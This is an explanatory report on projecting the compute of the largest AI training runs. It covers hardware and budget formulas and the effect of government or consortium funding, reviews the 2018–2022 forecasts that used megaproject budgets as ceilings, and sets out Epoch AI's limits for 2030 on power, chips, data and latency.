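# Projecting the largest AI training runs when governments or consortia add to company investment

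## How the size of a training run is projected

AI developers train a model by having it make predictions about very large quantities of text, images or other data. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that later predictions come closer. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind that produces one model. Researchers measure its size by the amount of computing it uses, or "compute", in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals). Because the totals are so large, they write 1e26 for a 1 followed by 26 zeros. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2e25 FLOP. The largest run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases many forecasters use, puts it at about 5e26 FLOP.

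Forecasts of training compute have several practical uses. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that models trained on more compute perform better, so the size of next year's largest run is a rough guide to what next year's best model can do. Compute thresholds also appear in regulation. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 1e25 FLOP, and a framework that the Biden administration issued in its last days set a threshold of 1e26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of public models above the EU threshold at about 30 in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, which greatly affects how large the office supervising them must be. Electricity planners also need these forecasts, because Epoch AI and EPRI, the power industry's research institute, expect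 the largest single runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

Most forecasters assume that companies will pay for the largest training run. Some ask how much larger it would be if one or more governments added money, combined the companies' resources, or made it easier to build power stations and data centres. To answer this, they project the size of the run without government involvement and estimate how much that involvement would change it. They calculate both with a few lines of multiplication.

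### Counting chips

The most direct calculation starts from the hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds**

FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: operations per second. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, with a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a run really achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilization:

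100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5e26 FLOP

That is about 17 times the compute of GPT-4. Because newer chips are faster, forecasters convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* equates a million of Google's TPUv7 chips to about 2.3 million H100e.

Peak speed and utilization both depend on how the model is trained. Peak speed varies with how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 manages 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 2e15 on 8-bit ones, so the cluster above yields 7e26 FLOP if the developer trains in 8-bit at the same utilization. Two forecasts can therefore differ by a factor of two just because they assume different number formats. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilization for large distributed runs. Utilization is lower during reinforcement learning, the phase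 in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards its successes, because much of the work is generating answers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume at most 20% for this phase. If developers move more of a run into it, 40% becomes an optimistic assumption for the run as a whole.

Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020, and gives economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers must add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

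Even the size of past training runs is uncertain. When a developer discloses the chips, the training time and the utilization, Epoch AI considers its estimate accurate to within a factor of three either way. When it has to guess most of these, as with GPT-4, the margin widens to a factor of about 31. Disclosure has also become rare. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no training compute figures for 19 of 27 closed systems (those whose developers keep the model itself private), including all those in the sample released in 2026. Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP, is the largest known run, but larger ones may well exist.

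### Counting money

Governments usually announce budgets, not chips, so a second formula starts from dollars:

**training compute = budget × hardware share × price-performance × utilization × seconds**

The hardware share is the part of the budget that goes on computing equipment. Price-performance is the speed that each dollar of equipment buys. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Epoch AI's estimate for a US national project, use a hardware share of 0.8 and a price-performance of 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar. At those values $5.7 billion pays for the cluster in the first example:

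$5.7 billion × 0.8 × 2.2e10 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5e26 FLOP

A figure of 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar works out to about $45,000 per H100, but Epoch AI puts the chip alone at $26,000 in 2025. Servers and networking plausibly explain most of the gap. Dividing a whole budget by the price of the chip alone will overstate the compute by a factor of more than two.

The formula also counts the full purchase price of the chips as the cost of the run, although the chips keep working for years afterwards. Denain and Wu assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a chip similar to the H100. At that rate, renting the chips for the same 100 days would cost $360 million to $720 million. "A $5 billion training run" can therefore mean a run on $5 billion of equipment or one with a $5 billion rental bill, and the second is roughly ten times larger.

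When the money is spent also matters. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a range of 36 to 66%. Most of the gain came in a burst when Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced earlier chips. If that rate holds, a government that spreads a budget evenly over five years gets nearly two thirds of its computing speed from the last two years of spending.

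### Counting down from the world's chips

Neither formula reveals how many chips a developer will have, or how many it will commit to one model. For that, forecasters often work from the top down:

**chips in the largest run = world chip stock × one developer's share × share of its compute used in one run**

They then put the result into the hardware formula. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, does this for an imagined training run between July 2025 and February 2026. It assumes that the world has 18 million H100e, the leading company uses 9% of them, and the company devotes 40% of its share to training. That leaves about 650,000 H100e, which would produce 4e27 FLOP over eight months at 30% utilization.

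The world stock of chips is the best known of the three inputs, but it is still uncertain. Chipmakers do not consistently publish volumes, and the high end of most of Epoch AI's sales estimates is about twice the low end. Chips also take time to install, so some of those sold are not yet working. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Of those, 16 million were working by then if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

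Developers' shares are harder to estimate because the leading companies rent much of their computing capacity or share it with a parent company. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, and it did so in units of electrical power. From those disclosures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The central estimate is 11% of the world's working chips assuming the shorter installation time and 15% assuming the longer. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and its other services.

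The weakest part of the projection is the share of a developer's compute that goes into one run. A developer's chips also serve users, generate training data and run experiments, including the trial or "derisking" runs that Epoch AI leaves out when it estimates the cost of a final run. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings gave the figures. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development. Together, these fractions suggest that final runs for all the models a developer releases, not only the largest, take 5 to 11% of its compute over a year, equivalent to 18 to 41% of its chips for 100 days. Epoch AI's projection that runs of 2e29 FLOP will be physically possible by 2030 allows a single run to use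 up to 80% of a developer's capacity, more than four times the low end of that range.

The share of a developer's compute that goes to its largest training run can also change. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI notes was an exception to OpenAI's habit of scaling up about a hundredfold with each generation. Kumar and Manning instead consider the largest run's share of a year's training compute across all released models. That share was 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022. When they test their model on past years, they sample the share from a range of 5 to 50%.

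The chain is loose, but it is a good check on trend lines. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, but the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. Training compute can outgrow the stock only if runs get longer, leading developers hold a larger share of the stock, or each run uses a larger share of its developer's compute, and all of these have limits. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80%.

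### The baseline and the public adjustment

A baseline is a projection that assumes no new government or consortium project. The public adjustment is the forecaster's change to the baseline to account for such a project, expressed as a multiple of compute or as years gained or lost. Epoch AI recommends growth of 4 to 5x a year as the starting expectation, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

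Projections of the largest training run vary widely even without public funding. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest run from investment, price-performance and duration. On its median path, the hardware for that run costs $200 billion in 2030. The figure is $30 billion if disappointing progress stops companies from building beyond the clusters already under way, and $1 trillion if investors become convinced that widespread automation is imminent. Differences in private investment alone account for this 33-fold range. The effect of a public project that doubled or quadrupled the largest run would be hard to distinguish from this variation, so an unusually large run in 2030 would not by itself be evidence that public action had worked.

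Public action can increase the size of the largest run by adding money, pooling resources, or speeding up construction. Added money increases the budget term, but it allows a larger run only if suppliers can produce more chips. Otherwise, it mostly raises prices. In May 2026, Epoch AI described supply as tight, with the hourly price of AI chips up about 30% that year.

Pooling puts several developers' compute under one project, which raises that project's share of total compute without adding chips. The five developers in Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates together had 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. A project that combined all five fleets and gave one run the same share of its compute as OpenAI does could therefore train with 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI could alone. Berg and Ho estimate the gain from consolidating US compute at four to five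 times. The gain shrinks as the industry concentrates, and a developer that already has half of all compute can at most double its largest run by pooling.

Faster building shortens lead time, the delay between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, according to *Trends in AI*, while Epoch AI's projection for 2030 allows three to five years for substantial new power supply. Quicker permits or priority for scarce equipment make the same capacity available sooner. They help only when the developer is held back by sites and power, because a data centre finished early sits unused if chips are short.

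### Additionality and double counting

Suppose companies are on course to install 100,000 chips and a government pays for 50,000. If companies would have bought 30,000 of those anyway, the total is 120,000. Additionality is the share of public support that produces computing nobody would otherwise have built, which here is 20,000 of the 50,000 chips, or 40%. A forecaster who adds all 50,000 to the baseline counts 30,000 chips twice and gets a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 1.2.

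It is easy to count the same chips twice, because baselines extrapolate the whole industry's purchases and a public budget may pay for some of those same purchases. Berg and Ho consider investment of $244 billion a year, which they note is in line with a simple extrapolation of Nvidia's sales to US companies. For electricity, they look to 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that developers had already planned for 2027, much of it for data centres. On those figures, a national project would largely redirect chips and power that were already expected. It could still carry out a far larger training run than any one company by pooling those chips, but multiplying that gain by a further factor for the added money would count them again.

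Additionality also depends on the year being projected. Support that brings a data centre forward from 2029 to 2028 adds a data centre in 2028 and nothing in 2029.

### Turning multiples into years

Some forecasters give the effect of public action as a multiple of compute and others as time. If the baseline grows by a factor *g* each year, a multiplier *m* is worth

**years gained = ln *m* / ln *g***

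where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is the time that the baseline would need to grow *m*-fold without help. A fourfold gain on a baseline that grows 4x a year is worth exactly one year.

| Multiplier | Baseline grows 3x a year | 4x a year | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.37 years | 0.29 years | 0.25 years |
| 2x | 0.63 years | 0.50 years | 0.43 years |
| 4x | 1.26 years | 1.00 year | 0.86 years |
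| 10x | 2.10 years | 1.66 years | 1.43 years |

Conversely, *t* years correspond to a multiple of *g* to the power *t*, so saving half a year in construction is equivalent to a multiple of at most 2.2x when the baseline grows 5x a year. A given multiple corresponds to less time when the industry grows faster. The gain also lasts only while the public project keeps growing at the baseline's pace. If it makes one purchase and stops, companies on a 4x trend overtake a fourfold lead after a year. On the same trend, a public cluster planned at four times the size of the largest private one but finished a year late would only match the largest private one at that time.

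## Forecasts of 2018 to 2022 that used government budgets as the ceiling

In May 2018, OpenAI published an analysis which found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, growing roughly elevenfold a year. Hardware was getting cheaper far more slowly, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising steeply, and several researchers asked when nobody would be able to pay for the next one. They based their upper limit on what the US government, the richest buyer they could think of, had spent on two of its most expensive technical projects, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

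### Carey's ceiling of 1% of GDP

The forecast in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) required three numbers: the cost of the largest training runs in 2018, the growth rate of that cost, and the most that anyone could spend.

Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in 0.97 years. Hardware was improving tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the recent one, so Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind that cost about $10 million including preliminary experiments. Carey set the ceiling for a government at 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, and the ceiling for a company at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year.

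Going from $10 million to $200 billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or 4.3 tenfold steps. The company ceiling is 3.3 steps away.

Government: 4.3 × 1.13 to 1.39 years ≈ 4.9 to 6.0 years

Companies: 3.3 × 1.13 to 1.39 years ≈ 3.7 to 4.6 years

Carey rounded these to 5 to 6 years and 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years, which is why Carey gave ten years as the outer limit. Carey made a small error in the calculation by using 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, instead of 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this gives 4.5 to 5.5 years for the government and 3.5 to 4.2 years for companies.

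Carey's adjustment for public funding multiplies the budget by ten, but this extends the trend by only 1.1 to 1.4 years because training costs grow so quickly.

### Lohn and Musser's three limits

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the same trend with a doubling time of 3.4 months. The trend implied a training run of about 9e25 FLOP by the end of 2021, which would have cost $450 million at Google's cloud prices. If the trend continued, one run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022. It would pass the cost of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, a year of Apollo spending ($450 billion on their figures) in October 2024, and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the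 run would pass GDP only eleven months later than that.

They also considered chip supply. From shipments and revenue shares, they estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. If the trend continued, a model finished in December 2025 would have needed all of those chips for three years. They noted that a tenfold error in the supply estimate would move the date by only about a year. Shortages could also raise prices, as they already had for graphics chips.

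The third limit was engineering. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and as developers split them over thousands of chips, data traffic between the chips slowed training. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already. They advised governments to invest in talented researchers and not simply outspend rivals on computing. They also doubted that the National AI Research Resource, a planned US programme to support academic researchers, could match the major laboratories' compute.

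### Cotra's slower path to the same ceiling

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system as consequential as the industrial revolution, using the human brain as a guide to the compute required. Cotra therefore had to project spending on a single final training run decades ahead.

Cotra assumed that spending would grow rapidly to $1 billion in 2025. According to passages from the draft quoted in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Cotra expected money to become noticeably harder to raise after that, so that spending would double only every two years and reach $100 billion by 2040. Steady doubling every two years would give $181 billion by then, but Cotra's curve flattens as it approaches a ceiling of 1% of the richest country's GDP. That ceiling rises by 3% a year with the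 economy.

Cotra also derived the ceiling from megaprojects. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on compute forecasting, gives the starting figure as about 0.5% of GDP a year for four years (another summary of the draft has 0.75%). Cotra raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total, reasoning that advanced AI would be worth more than an atomic bomb or a Moon landing. Cotra assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final run, which leaves 1% for the run. Carey's ceiling is the same percentage but covers the whole project, since the $10 million starting cost already included preliminary experiments, so Cotra's ceiling allows a project five times as large.

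### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Limit on one run or experiment | When the projected cost reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | $20 billion, companies | spring 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey | $200 billion, US government | mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| Lohn and Musser | $450 billion, a year of Apollo | October 2024 |
| Lohn and Musser | all data-centre AI chips for three years | December 2025 |
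| Lohn and Musser | US GDP | June 2026 |
| Cotra | $100 billion, on the way to 1% of GDP | 2040 |

No known run has come near any of these limits. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion. Buying enough hardware to do the run in 100 days would cost about $8 billion, or 4% of Carey's government ceiling. An undisclosed run could be larger, but it would have to be far larger to come near the limits.

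Carey presented his dates as the latest at which the trend could end, as did Lohn and Musser. They were right, since the trend broke well before anyone ran out of money. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a House committee in 2018 that it would continue for another five years on proven hardware, which Carey called a bold prediction. GPT-3, released in 2020, used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Extrapolating Carey's trend gives about 1.7e28 FLOP by mid-2023, roughly 800 times the compute used for GPT-4, which was released that year.

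These forecasts went wrong partly because of their starting points. AlphaGo Zero was an extreme outlier, and by Epoch AI's estimates no run cost more for about four years. Lohn and Musser's starting cost of $450 million was also too high, because they took it from the trend rather than from a real model. Epoch AI was 70% confident that the most expensive run of 2021 cost less than a tenth of that. Lohn and Musser replied that they had meant to show that the trend could not last, and that the exact starting cost made little difference to that conclusion.

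Their chip estimate was also too high. They assumed that data centres received 37% of Nvidia's chips because data centres brought in 37% of its revenue, although they acknowledged that data-centre chips cost more than most others. The resulting stock of about 105 million chips at the end of 2022 would have had twice the combined working speed of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

Training compute has nevertheless kept growing at about 5x a year, though a speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* thought the rate had probably slipped a little below that because large data centres take so long to build. Lohn and Musser were therefore right about the old trend but expected too sharp a slowdown after it. They wrote that a year-long run on 83,000 GPUs, costing over $2 billion, was well within a nation-state's budget. Such a run would use about 4e26 FLOP at the chip speed they assumed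 elsewhere. Less than four years later, the private company xAI had trained Grok 4 with slightly more compute.

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was the most accurate. It was close to the likely cost of Grok 4, although a later critique, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, considered it too high. In 2023, Epoch AI extrapolated past costs to only $60 million by the start of 2025. Its adjusted best guess was $380 million, with a 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion.

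It is too early to judge the slowdown that Cotra expected after 2025, and cost projections depend heavily on it. If the compute used in the largest run keeps growing 5x a year while chips deliver 49% more compute per dollar each year, the run's cost rises about 3.4x a year and reaches $200 billion around 2030. Fortune (2024) reported a similar extrapolation, to $140 billion by 2030, which Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla called naive. Epoch AI's best guess in 2023 was that the cost of a run would reach 1% of 2021 US GDP, or $233 billion, in 2040, with a range from 2033 to 2062.

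### Why the Manhattan Project can be 1% or 0.4% of GDP

The forecasters disagree even about how much the historical projects cost. Carey puts the Manhattan Project's peak spending at around 1% of GDP, but the passage quoted in support divides the project's three-year cost of $2 billion by the GDP of 1945 alone. Spread over three years, the cost averages about 0.3% of GDP a year. Berg and Ho use investment at the project's peak, which was about 0.4% of GDP. Most of the gap between 1% and 0.4% therefore comes from comparing a three-year total with an annual rate.

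A government's purchase of one large cluster is a one-off, so it is best compared with the total cost of a past project. Technology companies' yearly capital expenditure should be compared with a yearly rate. Carey mixes total costs with yearly rates, because the Apollo figure is NASA's budget in its peak year, 1966, which was $4.5 billion out of a GDP of $815 billion, or 0.55%.

Lohn and Musser put Apollo's cost at 2.2% of GDP a year, four times the 0.55% given above. In 1966 that would have been $18 billion, but NASA's entire budget that year was $4.5 billion, so 2.2% is almost certainly a mistake. Using 0.55% lowers their Apollo threshold from $450 billion to about $110 billion, and the projected run's cost passes it seven months earlier.

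These discrepancies made little difference on the steep trends of 2018 and 2022. The full range from 0.4% to 2.2% moves Lohn and Musser's date by only eight months. If costs grow more slowly, at the 1.6x a year in Epoch AI's 2023 best guess, the same range makes a difference of nearly four years.

### Past megaprojects as an upper bound

The cost of the Manhattan Project shows what the US government was willing to pay for one project, but not the most it could have paid. According to Carey's own notes, US spending on nuclear weapons reached as much as 4.5% of GDP in the years after the war, which is a counterexample to treating the project's cost as a ceiling. A past budget is good evidence that a government can spend at least that much on a project it considers urgent. It is weak evidence of the most a government could spend, and an even weaker basis for a forecast, because most technologies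 never receive funding on that scale.

The larger mistake was to assume that the government would always be the richest buyer. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, nearly twice Carey's ceiling for the government and more than 1% of that year's GDP. Not all of it was for AI, and it paid for far more than one training run, so it does not refute a limit on the cost of a single run. But it shows that companies can raise this much money without the state. Carey based the limit on existing research budgets, but investors will finance much more if they expect AI to earn it back. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had no customers, so their budgets are a poor guide to what such investors will pay.

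A bigger budget does not shorten lead times either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute lengthens them by about a year.

Public money alone is a weaker reason for a large upward adjustment than it was in 2018. In Carey's forecast, a government could outspend the richest company ten to one. The five companies' capital expenditure is now forecast to roughly double in 2026, to about $760 billion. New public spending of 1% of US GDP, or about $300 billion a year, would add around 40% to that, even if none of it replaced company spending. If it all went to a single project, it would still be about twice the five companies' average capital expenditure.

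## Epoch AI's projection of what is physically possible by 2030

Carey, Cotra, and Lohn and Musser mostly asked who could pay for the next training run. In August 2024, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI put money aside and asked whether there would be enough electricity, chips and data to carry it out. Training compute was growing 4.1x a year, and Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had just released, had taken 3.8e25 FLOP. Six more years of growth at that rate gives

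3.8e25 × 4.1^6 ≈ 2e29 FLOP

which is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible by 2030.

Epoch AI's projection estimates how large a training run supply would allow. The cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI expressly left open whether companies or governments would pay for it. So 2e29 FLOP is better read as a rough upper limit for a baseline than as the baseline itself.

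Epoch AI examined four possible limits. For power and chips, it estimated the supply in 2030 and the share that one developer could devote to one run, then converted that share into FLOP for a run of two to nine months. For data and latency, it worked out the largest model that the available text, images and time would allow. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

| Limit | Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
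|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e for one run | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power has the lowest ceiling, followed by chips.

### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

An H100 draws 700 watts by itself and about 1,700 with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of them, so the run needed 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected power demand to grow by much less, for three reasons. Chips were becoming 28% more efficient each year, which would make them 4 times as efficient by 2030. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would halve the power needed. Runs were also getting 20% longer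 each year, and a run that lasts 3 times as long needs a third of the power at any moment.

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW, or about 6 GW

The assumption that training runs will get longer is the easiest to doubt. Epoch AI assumed a run three times as long as Llama's 72 days, or about 216 days. If the 2030 run lasted 100 days, it would need 12 GW. In its 2025 update with EPRI, Epoch AI expected durations to grow by only 10 to 20% a year, because developers want to release new models often. At 10%, the calculation above gives 9.5 GW. The update's range of 4 to 16 GW also allows for faster gains in chip efficiency. Epoch AI cautioned that it had not modelled whether anyone could supply that much power.

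Six gigawatts is more than Epoch AI expected any single campus to have. It based its range of 1 to 5 GW on projects under discussion in 2024, from Amazon's contract for 960 MW at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to a 5 GW campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning. A 5 GW campus could produce about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days and would need more than 300 days to reach 2e29.

### Spreading a run across several sites

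The alternative is to connect data centres in different regions. Epoch AI estimated that US data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024 and that this could grow 15% a year, to 90 GW in 2030. Non-AI uses would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most chips might hold 33% of the total, the share Epoch AI estimated for Google at the start of 2024. It could put 80% of its share into one run.

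30 GW × 33% × 80% = 30 GW × 26% ≈ 8 GW

The 80% comes from assuming that a developer needs as much compute to serve this year's models as it used to train them, and that its training compute quadruples next year. It will then have four units of compute for training for every one for serving, or 80% of the total.

Both factors in the calculation are uncertain. The 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small change in the assumed growth rate changes it a lot. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would get 12 GW, and at 20% it would get 61 GW. This sensitivity explains much of the width of Epoch AI's range of 2 to 45 GW for a single run.

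The distance between sites limits a training run less than the volume of data they have to exchange. After each batch of training data, the sites share their updates to the model. Signals take 110 milliseconds to travel an 11,000 km fibre loop around the US, which leaves time for 240 million updates in 300 days. A single 2024 network switch at each site would have limited the run to about 3e28 FLOP, but data centres can use many switches in parallel, and Epoch AI expected connections by 2030 that could support at least 3e29 FLOP. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

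Epoch AI also considered building power stations specifically for AI. This would be affordable, since by 2030 power for the chips would add about 40% to the price of the chips themselves. The US has built plants quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. Connecting the plants is harder, because in 2024 new generators waited five years on average for a grid connection, and transmission lines took about ten years. Epoch AI therefore assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. It thought that strong government support might loosen the political constraints, which makes power supply the most obvious area in its projection for public action.

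### Chips, data and latency

At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, a run of 2e29 FLOP would occupy 16 million H100e for six months. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with the supply of two inputs that were already scarce, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor) and advanced packaging (which joins memory and processor into one unit). Its median projection gave 100 million H100e for a single run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. In an extreme case where TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, gave all of its leading production lines to AI, the limit was roughly ten times higher.

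Chip production has kept up with the projection so far. If one run can use 26% of the world's chips, a run using 100 million H100e implies a world stock of about 385 million. The stock was 20 million at the end of 2025 and would have to grow 1.8x a year to reach that level by the end of 2030. It tripled in 2025. In 2024, packaging capacity grew faster than Epoch AI had assumed, and in 2025 its growth was near the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI later estimated TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

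The data limit depends on how much text a model of a given size needs. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and a common rule calls for 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

**training compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²**

The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of 8e28 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Images and video could make up the difference, but nobody knows how useful a second of video is for training compared with a sentence, so the range of estimates spans more than three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI left out synthetic data (text generated by models), which it thought could remove the limit if developers used roughly twice the compute. The formula also barely covers reinforcement learning, so the stock of human text becomes a weaker guide to how large a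 run can be as developers move more compute into that phase.

Latency is the least restrictive limit. A model processes each batch one layer after another, and chips must exchange results at every layer, so a batch takes a minimum time however many chips the developer has. Larger batches help up to a point, after which they use more compute without improving the model much. The number of batches in a nine-month run is therefore limited, and so is the size of the model. Epoch AI put the limit at 3e30 FLOP or more, at least 15 times its estimate for 2030.

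### Why growth may slow before then

Even if the inputs for a training run exist in 2030, a developer may not have ordered them in time. In a later analysis, Epoch AI argued that compute will grow more slowly as projects get larger, because lead times get longer. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A very large campus with its own power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, chipmakers need new factories, which take four to five years to build. Across this range, each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year on average.

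Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and was increasing it 2.2x a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times move the date to about 2035. A one-year delay for each tenfold increase would explain less than two of those five years. The rest comes from investors, who are expected to wait for the results of one round before financing the next, with each round taking longer than the last.

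Much of the projected slowdown therefore depends on investors' caution. A buyer who committed to several rounds at once could avoid part of it, and Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten lead times by spending money up front. It also notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, instead of the typical one to two years, and that the effect may be as small as four months per tenfold step. Private investors have not shown much caution yet, since the largest technology companies are still raising their capital expenditure steeply in 2026. The slowdown would affect single training runs later, because developers can sustain growth of 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute.

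A separate limit applies to the length of a run. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. An earlier start gives more time for training but commits the developer to older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year, the best length is

**longest useful run = 1 / ln *g* years**

An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the longest worthwhile training run at about 15 months, which corresponds to combined progress of 2.2x a year. Epoch AI now estimates that compute per dollar improves 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, for combined progress of 4.05x. At that rate, the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

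The 216-day run behind the 6 GW estimate is within the limit on useful run length, but the 300-day run on a 5 GW campus exceeds it. Once runs reach the limit, clusters must grow 5x a year instead of 3.6x to keep training compute growing 5x a year. Public money does not raise this limit, and if it speeds up research on chips or algorithms, the limit becomes shorter.

### Power and grid connections in 2026

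AI data centres have obtained power faster than the 2024 projection implied. Epoch AI expected AI in the US to have 30 GW by 2030, but AI data centres worldwide already had roughly that much at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Tom's Hardware reports on a newer forecast in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The forecast comes from the November 2026 outlook of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. The IEA expects data centres of all kinds to grow from 120 GW now to 240 GW by the end of the decade, with AI accounting for three quarters of the increase. This growth would bring AI to about 120 GW. If half is in the US, as Epoch AI and EPRI assumed in 2025, the country will have 60 GW for AI, twice what Epoch AI projected in 2024.

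However, the share of chips assumed to be available to one run now looks too high. OpenAI had 11 to 15% of the world's working chips at the end of 2025, not the 33% assumed. If a developer with that share put 80% of it into one run, it would have 5 to 7 GW, about enough for 2e29 FLOP. If it used only 18 to 41% of its chips, the share that recent final runs suggest, for 100 days, the run would reach 2e28 to 5e28 FLOP. These figures are rough, but they show that a developer would have to put far more of its chips than usual into one run to reach 2e29 FLOP. A pooled project could close that gap without new power stations.

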